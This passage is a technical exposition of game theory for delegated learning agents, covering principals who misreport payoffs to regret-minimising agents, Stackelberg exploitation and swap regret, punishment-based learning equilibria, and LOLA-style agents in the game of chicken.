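The agents minimise regret. An agent's regret is the total payoff it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, with the other agent's moves held fixed, minus the payoff it actually earned. A regret-minimising agent's regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Many standard algorithms have this property, including online gradient descent, which is a naive learner with suitably small steps.

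When both agents minimise regret, the frequencies of their joint moves approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over pairs of moves in which neither player would do better on average by playing one fixed move throughout. If a game has several such equilibria, the play of some regret-minimising agents never converges, even on average. Kolumbus and Nisan therefore focused on games with only one.

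Their first example is a game in which the row player has a dominant strategy. These are the row player's true payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 4 |

The column player prefers Right by one point if the row player chooses Top, and Left by one point if the row player chooses Bottom. When the users report honestly, the row agent learns to play Bottom, the column agent learns to play Left, and the row user gets 2 points.

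Now suppose the row user reports 5 instead of 1 for Top and Left. Bottom is no longer dominant in the reported game, whose only equilibrium is mixed. If L is the column agent's probability of playing Left, the row agent is indifferent when

5L + 3(1 − L) = 2L + 4(1 − L)

which gives an L of one quarter. The row agent plays Top half the time, and the row user's true payoff rises to 3. Larger false reports push L towards zero and the payoff towards 3.5. That is what the row user could get by publicly committing to Top slightly more than half the time, since the column player would then always choose Right.

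The column user can misreport too. Their true payoff for Top and Left is 3, but if they report just under 4, the row agent plays Top almost always. The outcome is then close to Top and Right, where the row user gets 3 and the column user gets 4. Both do better than with honest reports.

Kolumbus and Nisan generalised the first half of this example. Suppose one user has a dominant strategy but would get a different outcome as Stackelberg leader. If this user can misreport freely enough, honesty is not an equilibrium, because the user gains by reporting payoffs that make the Stackelberg action look dominant. The false report commits the user's agent to that action, since the agent learns to play it whatever the other agent does, and an honest opponent's agent learns the best reply.

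### Two firms that understate their costs

Misreporting can also leave both users worse off. In Kolumbus and Nisan's main market example, two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2. If the firms report unit costs of k₁ and k₂ to their agents, the agents' average play converges to

output₁ = (1 + k₂ − 2k₁) / 3

and the same with the firms exchanged. Each firm's true profit is its output times the difference between the price and 1/2.

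| Reported costs (firm 1, firm 2) | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 (both honest) | 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

Reporting a cost of 3/8 is firm 1's best reply to an honest rival. Its agent then overproduces, which would lower profit if the rival's output stayed the same, but the rival's agent cuts its output by a quarter. Firm 1 earns the profit of a Stackelberg leader. Firm 2 then has a reason to understate its cost too. In equilibrium, both firms report 2/5 and earn less than they would with honest reports.

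Fershtman and Judd's formulas give the same result. For these costs, the owners in their model choose a w of 0.8, so the managers act as if each unit cost 2/5, and each owner earns 1/50. The learning agents reach this result without seeing any contract, since they respond only to each other's output.

If each firm can report only 1/2 or 2/5, the choice between honesty and misreporting is a prisoner's dilemma. These are the profits of the firm on the left, in thousandths:

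| | Other reports 1/2 | Other reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports 1/2** | 27.8 | 17.8 |
| **Reports 2/5** | 31.1 | 20.0 |

Customers gain from the firms' dilemma because they pay less.

A firm with much lower costs than its rival can escape the dilemma by driving the rival out. If the true costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the cheaper firm earns about 0.111 when both report honestly. By reporting 0.2, it lowers the price to 0.6, at which the rival's agent stops producing, and its own profit rises to 0.12. In games like matching pennies, each user can usually gain by misreporting alone, but if both misreport, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

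Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), found that the usual advice to bidders is reversed when they use learning agents. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves should bid what the item is worth to them, but users of learning agents can gain by misreporting that value to their agents. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, people who bid for themselves should bid less than the item is worth to them, but users of learning agents do best to report its value truthfully.

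### False reports in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a principal gains nothing by misreporting against an honest agent. The honest agent learns to defect whatever it faces, so even a Stackelberg leader would do best to defect, and the result is mutual defection, as it is under honest reports. If a false report makes the principal's own agent cooperate with probability x, the principal earns 10 − 10x, which is never more than the 10 it earns by reporting honestly. Honest reporting by both principals is therefore an equilibrium.

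Two false reports can do much better. Suppose both principals tell their agents that mutual cooperation is worth R′ instead of 30, and report the other payoffs truthfully. If the other agent cooperates with probability y, cooperating changes an agent's reported payoff by

y(R′ − 40) − 10(1 − y)

which is positive when

y > 10 / (R′ − 30)

If R′ is above 40, cooperating gives each agent a higher reported payoff than defecting, provided its partner cooperates often enough. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the reported game, but so is mutual defection. Regret-minimising agents can reach either one, depending on their starting policies. Two naive learners that each start with a 50% chance of cooperating learn to cooperate if R′ is above 50 and to defect if it is below 50.

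A principal who goes back to giving its agent an honest objective does not gain in the long run. The honest agent learns to defect, which lowers y below the other agent's threshold, so that agent learns to defect too. Both principals then earn 10 per game instead of 30. The honest principal earns up to 40 per game before the other agent learns to defect, but this temporary gain does not affect its long-run average. For the same reason, using a false R′ against an honest agent does not lower a principal's long-run average.

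The danger comes from opponents that cooperate just often enough to keep the agent cooperating. If the agent always cooperates and an opponent cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the opponent earns 40 − 10y and the agent's principal earns 30y.

| | R′ = 45 | R′ = 55 | R′ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the opponent must cooperate | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| Opponent's payoff at that level | 33.3 | 36 | 38 |
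| Misreporting principal's payoff | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Two naive learners that start at 50% | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A high R′ makes cooperation easy both to reach and to exploit. If R′ is above 60, the principal can end up with less than the 10 it would get from mutual defection. A value between 50 and 60 avoids this and still raises cooperation among naive learners from 50% to 100%, though an exploited principal would keep little of the benefit.

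The opponent's principal can cause this exploitation by also making a false report. Suppose they report a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0 for cooperating with a defector. Their agent then prefers to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, and the only equilibrium of the reported game is mixed. The first agent cooperates 99% of the time, and the exploiting agent cooperates exactly at the first agent's threshold. With an R′ of 45, the exploiting principal gets 33.0 and the other gets 20.1. With an R′ of 80, they get 37.7 and 6.1, respectively.

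So if principals may misreport any payoff, two equal reports of R′ are not an equilibrium. The incentive to deviate shrinks as R′ approaches 40. At R′ = 41 the exploiter would earn at most 30.9, but the agents would have to start out cooperating more than 91% of the time.

Real payments between the agents would be more robust, because they change what the other agent's principal actually earns. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) extends the study of users' incentives to such payments. In the running example, a principal could promise to pay 11 each time the other agent cooperates. Cooperating costs that agent 10, so even an honest agent learns to cooperate. The paying principal earns 29 by defecting against it, compared with 10 when both agents defect. If both principals make the promise, both agents cooperate, the payments cancel out and each principal earns 30. A principal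 who then withdraws the promise earns only 11, because the other agent defects.

### What a strategic opponent can extract

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a strategic player can earn over many rounds against a regret-minimising agent. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the payoff from committing to the best fixed mix of moves when the other side plays a best reply. (If several replies are equally good, the benchmark assumes the one that suits the leader.)

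Under mild conditions, the strategic player can get arbitrarily close to this value by playing the Stackelberg mix in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best reply. If the learner kept playing anything else, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Whether the player can get more than the Stackelberg value depends on the game and the learning rule. Deng and colleagues proved that no strategy can beat this value by more than a vanishing amount per round if the learner has only two actions. The opponent's payoffs in the table for R′ are Stackelberg values of the reported game, so they are the most any opponent could average against those agents.

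Timing doesn't help either. Suppose an opponent cooperates for 1,000 rounds with an agent that was told an R′ of 45 and responds to the average of past play. The opponent can then defect for 500 rounds before that average falls to two thirds. Its own average payoff is

(1,000 × 30 + 500 × 40) / 1,500 = 33.3

as before. This limit doesn't hold under final-game scoring, where the opponent can defect at the end for a payoff of 40.

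An agent given its true payoffs avoids these problems but also misses out on cooperation. It calculates regret as if the other player's moves were fixed, so it counts each cooperation as a loss of 10, even against tit-for-tat. It therefore learns to defect against tit-for-tat and earns 10, unlike a naive learner that follows the payoff of the whole repeated game.

### Why three actions are different

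Deng and colleagues proved that, with three actions, a strategic player can sometimes beat the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. Such a learner almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is well below that of another. Common regret-minimising algorithms such as multiplicative weights are mean-based.

The following game, with invented payoffs, shows how this can happen. The first number in each cell is the strategic player's payoff and the second is the learner's.

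| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −9 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic player wants the outcome (Down, Right), but a learner that expects Down prefers Middle. To make Right a best reply, the player has to choose Up at least half the time, which reduces their average payoff to zero, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the strategic player instead chooses Up for 100 rounds and then Down for 100, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The learner plays Left throughout the first phase. Left's total then drops by 9 per round and falls below zero after 12 rounds. Middle starts the second phase at −100 and needs all 100 rounds to catch up with Right, whose total is always 0. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 88 rounds, and the strategic player earns 2 in each. The strategic player averages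 0.88 per round over the whole game, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

The learner has little regret, because it earned −8 in total and would have earned 0 by playing its best single action in every round. But in the 88 rounds in which it played Right, Middle would have earned it 88 points more. Swap regret counts this kind of loss because it allows a different replacement for each action the learner played, instead of one replacement for the entire game.

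A learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero keeps any opponent from earning more than the Stackelberg value. Across the rounds in which the learner played a particular action, that action must have been close to a best reply to the opponent's average play, because otherwise the learner would have swap regret. In those rounds, the opponent was therefore in effect playing a fixed mix against a best reply, which cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value.

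With two actions, the only possible replacements are always playing the first, always playing the second, and exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them equals the sum of the gains from the other two replacements, so an agent without ordinary regret has no swap regret either. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma therefore get the stronger protection automatically, at least if they choose between cooperating and defecting each round rather than among policies for a repeated game.

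In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) calculated the most that a strategic player could earn against any regret-minimising agent in a given game. The player can earn this maximum only against an agent designed to allow it. In some games, reaching it requires the learner to play dominated actions, which mean-based learners rarely do.

### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

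To use these strategies, the player must either know the learner's payoffs or work out the Stackelberg mix from the learner's responses. The time needed to work out the mix depends on how quickly the learner forgets.

Against a learner that adapts to recent play, such as online gradient descent, the player can try one mix for a while, observe the reply and then try another. A mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so each new mix has to outweigh all earlier play. If the history must double for every test, 20 tests take about a million rounds. Brown and colleagues constructed games in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against one mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any learner without swap regret. In those games, a learner without swap regret reveals its preferences sooner, although it can't be exploited beyond the Stackelberg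 value.

Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, avoided the exponential wait by seeking only a local optimum, a mix of actions that no small change would improve. Their player searches for this mix by changing the average of its past play only slightly at each step. For a fixed level of accuracy, the number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the game, but it grows exponentially with the accuracy required.

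In the prisoner's dilemma with a false R′, what such a local search finds depends on how the agents start. An opponent that starts by cooperating can gradually cooperate less until the other agent begins to defect, and so find the threshold without knowing R′. But if both agents start by defecting, cooperating slightly more only lowers the opponent's own payoff, so the search stays at mutual defection.

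### Learning rules that limit manipulation

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes a known method for converting any regret-minimising algorithm into one without swap regret, so anyone can protect their agent this way. The protection requires having no swap regret, because *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) showed that a strategic player can get more than the Stackelberg value against any other kind of learner in some game.

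The guarantee no longer holds when several learners face one strategic player. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers whose pricing algorithms all deal with the owner of an online marketplace. Even if no seller's algorithm has swap regret, the owner may gain by changing strategy over time instead of keeping to a fixed mix of actions. The researchers designed algorithms that jointly prevent this without sharing any private randomness, but they have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can give the same guarantee for all games.

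Most advertisers have budgets, which also change the problem. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives a fast learning algorithm that never overspends and limits any opponent to a budget-adjusted version of the Stackelberg value.

These agents are protected from manipulation, but they are not always the best choice for both principals. Brown and colleagues found that two agents without swap regret can be an equilibrium of the delegation game only if their joint play can give both principals their Stackelberg values. Mutual defection meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma, so two honest regret-minimising agents are an equilibrium with a payoff of 10 each, a third of the payoff from cooperation. The condition fails in almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium, and at least one principal would then gain by sending an agent that plays the Stackelberg mix.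 That agent and a learner without swap regret form an equilibrium, according to *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024), but the first principal has to know enough about the game to find the mix.

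## Pairs of learning rules that neither principal wants to leave

In the prisoner's dilemma, two honest regret-minimising agents form an equilibrium of the delegation game, but they earn each principal only 10. Other pairs of learning rules can also form an equilibrium and earn each principal 30. These pairs rely on the threat of punishment: each agent learns to cooperate, and punishes the other if it seems to be doing anything else.

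A learning equilibrium is a pair of learning rules such that neither principal gains by submitting a different rule. A pair can fail this condition even if the agents reach a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. For example, two naive learners always reach the Nash equilibrium of the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where they learn to defect. But if the principals receive discounted payoffs from the whole of training, each gains by submitting a faster learner. In the repeated game, a principal can gain by replacing a naive learner with a shaper such as M-FOS.

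### Punishment in an unknown game

The term comes from *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004). They argued that a designer who chooses a learning algorithm makes a move in a game against other designers, so the algorithms should be best replies to each other. Their agents don't know the payoffs at the start, and the algorithms must be best replies whatever the payoffs turn out to be.

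Efficiency also requires that the agents come close to their target payoffs, and that any deviation stop being profitable, within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the accuracy required. Brafman and Tennenholtz reason that a deviation is hardly irrational if it benefits the agent soon and harms it only after exponentially many rounds.

Their agents begin by trying every pair of moves in a fixed order, which takes four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. If both follow the schedule, they learn the game and play the target outcome from then on. If one departs from the schedule or the target, the other tries to minimize the deviator's payoff.

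The punisher may not yet know which moves hurt the deviator. It therefore assumes that every untried pair of moves gives the deviator nothing, and minimises the most the deviator could earn on that assumption. In each round, either the punishment works as well as it would if all the payoffs were known, or the punisher discovers a new payoff. Because each player has two moves, the punisher can make at most four such discoveries.

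Suppose one agent defects in the opening round, when the schedule calls for cooperation, and earns 40. The other agent has now observed that cooperating can give the deviator 40, but it hasn't tried defecting, so it defects, and the deviator never earns more than 10 again.

If the target is a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, this method only produces mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. A second version targets the highest total payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. In some games, the highest total would leave one agent worse off than it could be on its own, so this version allows payments between the agents. The prisoner's dilemma needs no payments because it is symmetric. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that both versions exist for all repeated games in which the agents see each other's moves and payoffs.

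If the agents see only moves, there may be no such equilibrium. In the following game, the first number is the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

In the first game, Left is the better move for the column player whatever the row player does, so the only equilibrium is Top and Left. In the second game, the row player's payoffs are the same, but Right is always better for the column player, so the only equilibrium is Bottom and Right. A row player who can't see the column player's payoffs can't tell the games apart. In the first game, the column player can therefore act as if they were in the second, which raises their own payoff from 9 to 10 and lowers the row player's from 6 to 1. A principal can gain in a similar way by giving their own agent a false objective.

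Punishment also lowers the punisher's own payoff, from 30 to 10 in the prisoner's dilemma. A person might prefer to forgive, but an agent that its principal cannot recall will carry out the threat. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2012) adds the requirement that the rules still be in equilibrium after agents have failed to follow them for a finite time.

### Learning tit-for-tat

Agents in larger games can't try every combination of moves before they start cooperating. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for agents that improve by small updates while they play. They call it learning tit-for-tat:

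1. The principals agree on a welfare function, which combines their payoffs into one number to maximise, such as the sum. They also agree on a type of algorithm for maximising it.
2. Each agent trains a cooperative policy to maximise welfare and a punishment policy to minimise the other agent's payoff.
3. Each agent tests whether the other is also learning to maximise welfare.
4. If the test fails, the agent plays its punishment policy for a limited time and then goes back to cooperating.

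Defecting here means departing from the agreed way of learning, so an agent that plays badly because it has just begun to learn is not defecting.

The test is simple when each agent can observe the other's policy and check it against the agreed algorithm. Clifton and Riché divide time into blocks. In each block, an agent spends some rounds improving its policy and the rest playing it. It cooperates if the other agent followed the algorithm throughout the previous block, and otherwise punishes for one block. They prove that two such agents form a learning equilibrium and reach at least a local maximum of welfare. The result applies to long-run average payoffs and assumes that the effects of any starting situation eventually fade, so no early mistake can do permanent damage. They call this assumption unrealistic and perhaps the most important obstacle to using the framework.

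If the agents see only moves, each has to infer how the other is learning. It compares two models of the other's recent moves, one that assumes the other follows the agreed algorithm and a flexible one fitted without that assumption. The agent draws 50 random samples from the last 200 observations and checks which model fits each sample better. It punishes the other agent if the first model fits worse in about 95% of the samples, averaged over recent tests.

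In ten runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of these agents learned to cooperate. In the Coin Game, they picked up only coins of their own colour. These agents knew the learning rate that a cooperative partner would use. The method also worked in the prisoner's dilemma when agents had to estimate that rate, but Clifton and Riché needed a fair amount of tuning to get the results they wanted. An agent could mistake a cooperative partner for a defector if the partner took a different, equally good route to a coin. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping the policies somewhat random.

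Against a naive learner, learning tit-for-tat ended in mutual defection, a payoff of −2 per round. M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner in a game with the same payoffs. So a principal who expects a naive opponent should send a rule other than learning tit-for-tat. An equilibrium only guarantees that each rule is a good reply to its partner, not to every opponent.

### How strict should the test be?

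A deviator may try to stay just below the threshold for punishment. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché built an exploiter that simulates the other agent's test, acts selfishly when it expects to pass, and otherwise cooperates. The learning tit-for-tat agents in this study announce when they are punishing, so that the other agent doesn't mistake the punishment for a new defection and retaliate.

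The next table gives average payoffs per round over 4,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the left agent's payoff first. A strict agent punishes if the cooperative model fits worse in 55% of samples, while a tolerant agent requires 95%. The exploiter assumes its opponent is tolerant.

| | Strict | Tolerant | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
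| **Tolerant** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Two tolerant agents do better than two strict ones, which probably punish each other by mistake. But the exploiter takes advantage of a tolerant agent, and does badly only if the opponent is strict.

The full table has three learning tit-for-tat agents and three exploiters. In its equilibrium, one principal sends the tolerant agent 88% of the time and the strict agent otherwise. The other principal, who may also choose exploiters, sends the strict agent 88% of the time and the exploiter that expects a tolerant opponent otherwise. They earn −1.23 and −1.08, much closer to the −1 for mutual cooperation than to the −2 for mutual defection. The standard errors are as large as 0.1, so the exact probabilities are only rough. In the last ten games, the payoffs for all pairings were within 0.03 of the payoff for full cooperation, so exploitation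 seems to be a problem mainly early in training.

### Scheduled exploration

The agents in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) avoid much of this guesswork by using a shared random seed to set the times at which they experiment. They treat an unusual move at one of those times as an experiment and an unusual move at any other time as a defection.

Their agents use Q-learning to estimate three payoffs for each player: what it earns by cooperating, the most it could earn by defecting, and the most it could earn while the others punish it. These estimates determine how long a punishment must last. In games where the highest total payoff is split unequally, the agents take turns getting the larger share.

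Jacq and colleagues proved that this rule is a learning equilibrium for symmetric repeated games, including games with several situations and more than two players. They also tested two selfish learning methods against the rule, and neither earned more than a copy of the rule did. In a three-player game about sharing a cake, a selfish Q-learner facing two agents that used the rule learned to take a third of the cake instead of trying to steal half.

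The theorem compares payoffs only after a sufficiently late stage of training, so it doesn't rule out deviations that raise a principal's payoff earlier. The rule also can't handle several agents that start to defect together, and it requires rivals to agree on a shared seed before their agents meet.

### How much punishment is enough

Jacq and colleagues calculate the number of punishments as

(payoff from defecting − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cooperating − payoff under punishment)

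rounded up. With the running payoffs this is (40 − 30) / (30 − 10) = 0.5, so one round of punishment is enough. A deviator averages 25 over the two rounds instead of 30. In practice, adding one more round made the rule noticeably more robust.

The formula assumes that the agent notices a defection at once. Suppose instead that it takes "lag" rounds to notice, and then punishes for "penalty" rounds. The deviator gains 10 per round during the lag and loses 20 per round during the penalty, so the threat works if

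20 × penalty > 10 × lag

The punishment must last more than half as long as the defection did. For example, an agent that needs 200 rounds of evidence must punish for more than 100 rounds.

Clifton and Riché's block scheme passes this test with the running payoffs because its blocks are equal in length, so the penalty lasts as long as the lag. But their theorem requires only that punishment be worse than cooperation, which doesn't seem to be enough. If T were 55 instead of 40, a principal could defect in every other block and average (55 + 10) / 2 = 32.5. Mutual cooperation would still give the highest total payoff, but deterring this deviation would take two blocks of punishment.

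The threat also works only if enough rounds remain to carry it out. Under summed scoring, a deviator who starts with fewer than 1.5 × lag rounds to go gains overall, even if the punishment lasts until the end. With a lag of 200, any defection that starts in the last 300 rounds is profitable. The best time to start is 200 rounds before the end, for a gain of 2,000 points. Averaged over training, that is 2 points per round if training lasts 1,000 rounds and 0.2 if it lasts 10,000. If training lasts fewer than 300 rounds, a principal can profitably send an agent that defects from the start.

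With a random end or discounting, and punishment that never stops, the condition becomes

d^lag > 1/3

where d is again the discount factor across rounds. With a lag of 1, this is the familiar threshold for tit-for-tat. With a lag of 200, d has to be above about 0.9945.

When only the final game is scored, deviation at the last update remains a problem unless the policies are transparent. A slow test for deviation makes this worse, because a deviator can then switch at any time in the last 200 updates without being caught. Punishing an earlier defection does not deter it either if the punishment ends before the final game.

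Some deviations may be too small to notice. If a test fails to detect an agent that defects in 5% of rounds, the deviator averages 30.5 points per round and its partner 28.5. A stricter test would detect more of these defections but also cause more false alarms. One false alarm after every 1,000 rounds of cooperation, followed by 100 rounds of mutual defection, would lower each principal's average by about 1.8 points, which is more than the partner loses to the undetected defections.

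### How far common rules are from equilibrium

Most learning rules contain no such threats. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, measure how much a principal could gain by abandoning a rule while the other principal keeps it:

rationality ratio = highest payoff from deviating / payoff from following the rule

A ratio of 1 means that deviating gains nothing. Fictitious play chooses the best response to the frequencies of the other player's past moves, and regret matching favours moves that would have done better so far. For both rules, the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

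Their example for fictitious play has the following form, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 1 | 3, 101 | 9, 100 |

Two agents using fictitious play settle on Top and Left, where the column player earns 10. The column player always earns less from Right than from Middle. But if the column player chooses Right in every round, the row player's agent learns to play Bottom, and the column player earns 100. The column player can therefore earn at least 10 times as much by abandoning fictitious play, and raising the payoffs of 100 and 101 would increase this ratio.

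In the prisoner's dilemma, however, fictitious play has a ratio of 1. It defects whatever the other agent does, so nobody can gain by deviating from it. The ratio measures stability, not how good the result is for the principals. It also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 100 to every payoff in the table would lower the ratio from 10 to about 1.8 without changing the incentives.

Bajaj and colleagues repaired both rules by adding punishment. Their agents first reveal the payoffs in a fixed order and then play as before. Fictitious play is predictable, so any unexpected move triggers permanent punishment. Regret matching is random, so the agent compares the frequencies of the other's moves with the expected ones over longer and longer periods. Both repaired rules have a ratio of 1, the second with high probability, if a punished agent does no better than it would have by following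 the rule. Since two agents with the same repaired rule behave as before, repaired fictitious play would still defect in the prisoner's dilemma. If the agents can't see each other's payoffs, in some games no rule can keep the ratio below any fixed limit.

In a related result, *Is Knowledge Power?* shows that in some games no equilibrium includes EXP3, a standard regret-minimising algorithm. If a buyer uses EXP3 in repeated sales, the seller can extract almost everything the item is worth to the buyer, who would then do better with another algorithm. If the seller extracts less, the seller has a reason to deviate.

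### When one principal knows more about the game

Unequal knowledge limits what the less informed principal can earn in equilibrium, even if the agents play forever. In an example from *Is Knowledge Power?*, the payoffs come from one of two equally likely games. The row player knows which, and the column player doesn't:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top, first game** | 16, 1 | 16, −32 |
| **Bottom, first game** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
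| **Top, second game** | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| **Bottom, second game** | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

If the column player knew the game and could commit first, they would choose Left in the first game and Right in the second, earning 1.5 on average. But their payoffs are the same in both games, so they have to infer the game from the row player's behaviour. In the second game, the row player earns much more if the column player chooses Left rather than Right, so the row player gains by always acting as if they were in the first game. This makes Right too risky for the column player.

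No equilibrium gives the column player the full 1.5. A similar example exists even if the column player starts with a signal that is almost always right. The informed player can reach their own Stackelberg value in some equilibrium of any such game. The column player could also reach theirs if they learned about the game from an independent source that became more and more accurate. If a firm relies on a better-informed rival's behaviour to understand the market, the rival has a reason to mislead it.

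If neither player starts fully informed, the one with the worse signal can still do better, because that player's own payoffs may reveal more about the game.

### Do the principals have to see each other's rules?

A principal can't know which rule a rival has submitted, but this is only a limited problem for all these equilibria because the punishment responds to behaviour. An agent that always cooperates does no harm, whatever its rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative move is clear from the start and each agent can observe whether the other made it. Two tit-for-tat agents can therefore sustain cooperation without inferring anything about each other's learning, if the end of the game is uncertain. Inference becomes necessary when agents still have to learn how to cooperate, because an inexperienced cooperator may make the same moves as a defector.

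The agreements that principals need beforehand are probably a greater obstacle. Learning tit-for-tat requires a common welfare function, compatible algorithms and honest announcements of punishment. The agents also have to know each other's payoffs. Clifton and Riché call this perhaps their most restrictive assumption, since principals could misreport their payoffs to get a better deal. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could propose the learning rules. If the rules were an equilibrium, the mediator would not need the power to enforce them.

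*Is Knowledge Power?* notes that verifying that two algorithms are in equilibrium may be computationally hard, and simulated tables test only the alternatives that someone thought to include. Principals may also disagree about the welfare function, although this is less of a problem in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, where 30 each is an obvious compromise.

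## When the principals prefer different outcomes: the game of chicken

In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, principals can easily agree that both agents should cooperate. In other conflicts each side prefers a different agreement, and the standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Hutter used these payoffs for the row player:

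| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | R = 30 | S = 0 |
| **Go straight** | T = 40 | P = −30 |

Only P differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where it was 10. Going straight is still the better reply to a player who swerves, but swerving is now the better reply to one who goes straight, so neither move is dominant. In two equilibria, one player goes straight and earns 40 while the other swerves and earns 0. In a third, both players randomise. If the other player swerves with probability y, swerving earns 30y on average and going straight earns 40y − 30(1 − y). These are equal when y is 3/4, and each player then expects 22.5. If both swerve, they earn 30 each, but that isn't an equilibrium of a single round.

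Chicken is a hard test for opponent shaping. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can make the other cooperate only by offering cooperation in return. In chicken, it can also do so by threatening to go straight, and the other agent can make the same threat.

### Who gives way

Hutter repeated the main experiments on transparent agents with these payoffs. When two naive learners met, one learned to always go straight and the other to always swerve, for an average of 20. Which agent learned to go straight depended on small differences in their starting parameters.

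The results for LOLA agents with different values of eta are below. Each entry is the payoff of the agent on the left, with a margin of error of up to 4 points.

| | Other's eta = 1 | Other's eta = 3 | Other's eta = 10 | Other's eta = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **eta = 1** | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| **eta = 3** | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| **eta = 10** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
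| **eta = 30** | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

An agent with an eta of 3 earns 33.0 against one with an eta of 1, which earns 9.8. Their total of 42.8 is barely above the 40 that two agents share when exactly one yields, so the first agent gains almost entirely at the other's expense. Looking further ahead doesn't help, since agents with an eta of 10 or 30 yield to agents with an eta of 1 or 3. An eta of 3 is within error of the best reply in every column, as it was in the prisoner's dilemma.

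But two principals who both choose 3 earn only about 21 each, hardly more than with naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma the same choice earned them 29.79. Each principal also faces a lot of risk. The margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs, compared with 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. A coin flip between 0 and 40 would have a standard deviation of 20, so most runs probably had a clear winner and a clear loser.

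An agent can win by committing to go straight. When an SOS agent with an eta of 3 met one with an eta of 1, the agent with the higher eta stopped predicting its opponent and went straight regardless. The other agent swerved every time and earned 0. Transparency made this possible, because a commitment works only if the other side can see it.

In chicken, repeated play did somewhat better than prediction in a single round. Both agents swerved more often in Hutter's repeated version over a wide range of eta, although the two versions had given similar results in the prisoner's dilemma.

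Other kinds of agents have the same difficulty. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that each pair of ordinary language-model learners settled on one of the two unequal equilibria. They also found that a shaper could steer an ordinary learner in this game too. When Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to their chicken tournament, every other entrant's average score fell, but the naive learner rose from fourth place to second.

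### Why both may go straight

The worst results came from the first-order versions of LOLA and SOS, which use the small-step approximation. With a high eta, both agents learned to go straight and earned −30.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the agents cannot predict each other and adjust their probabilities of swerving, x and y, directly. Agent 1's expected payoff is

u(x, y) = −30 + 30x + 70y − 40xy

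If both agents currently go straight, x and y are zero, and the three terms of agent 1's gradient are

naive: 30

anticipate: eta × 30 × (−40) = −1,200 eta

shape: eta × 70 × (−40) = −2,800 eta

The naive term favours swerving, because anything is better than a crash. The anticipate term is negative because agent 1 expects agent 2 to start swerving, which makes its own swerving less necessary. The shape term is negative because going straight gives agent 2 a stronger reason to swerve. If eta is above 0.0075, the sum is negative and agent 1 keeps going straight. Agent 2 makes the same calculation, so neither gives way. (The thresholds for Hutter's agents are different, because those agents adjust sigmoid parameters.)

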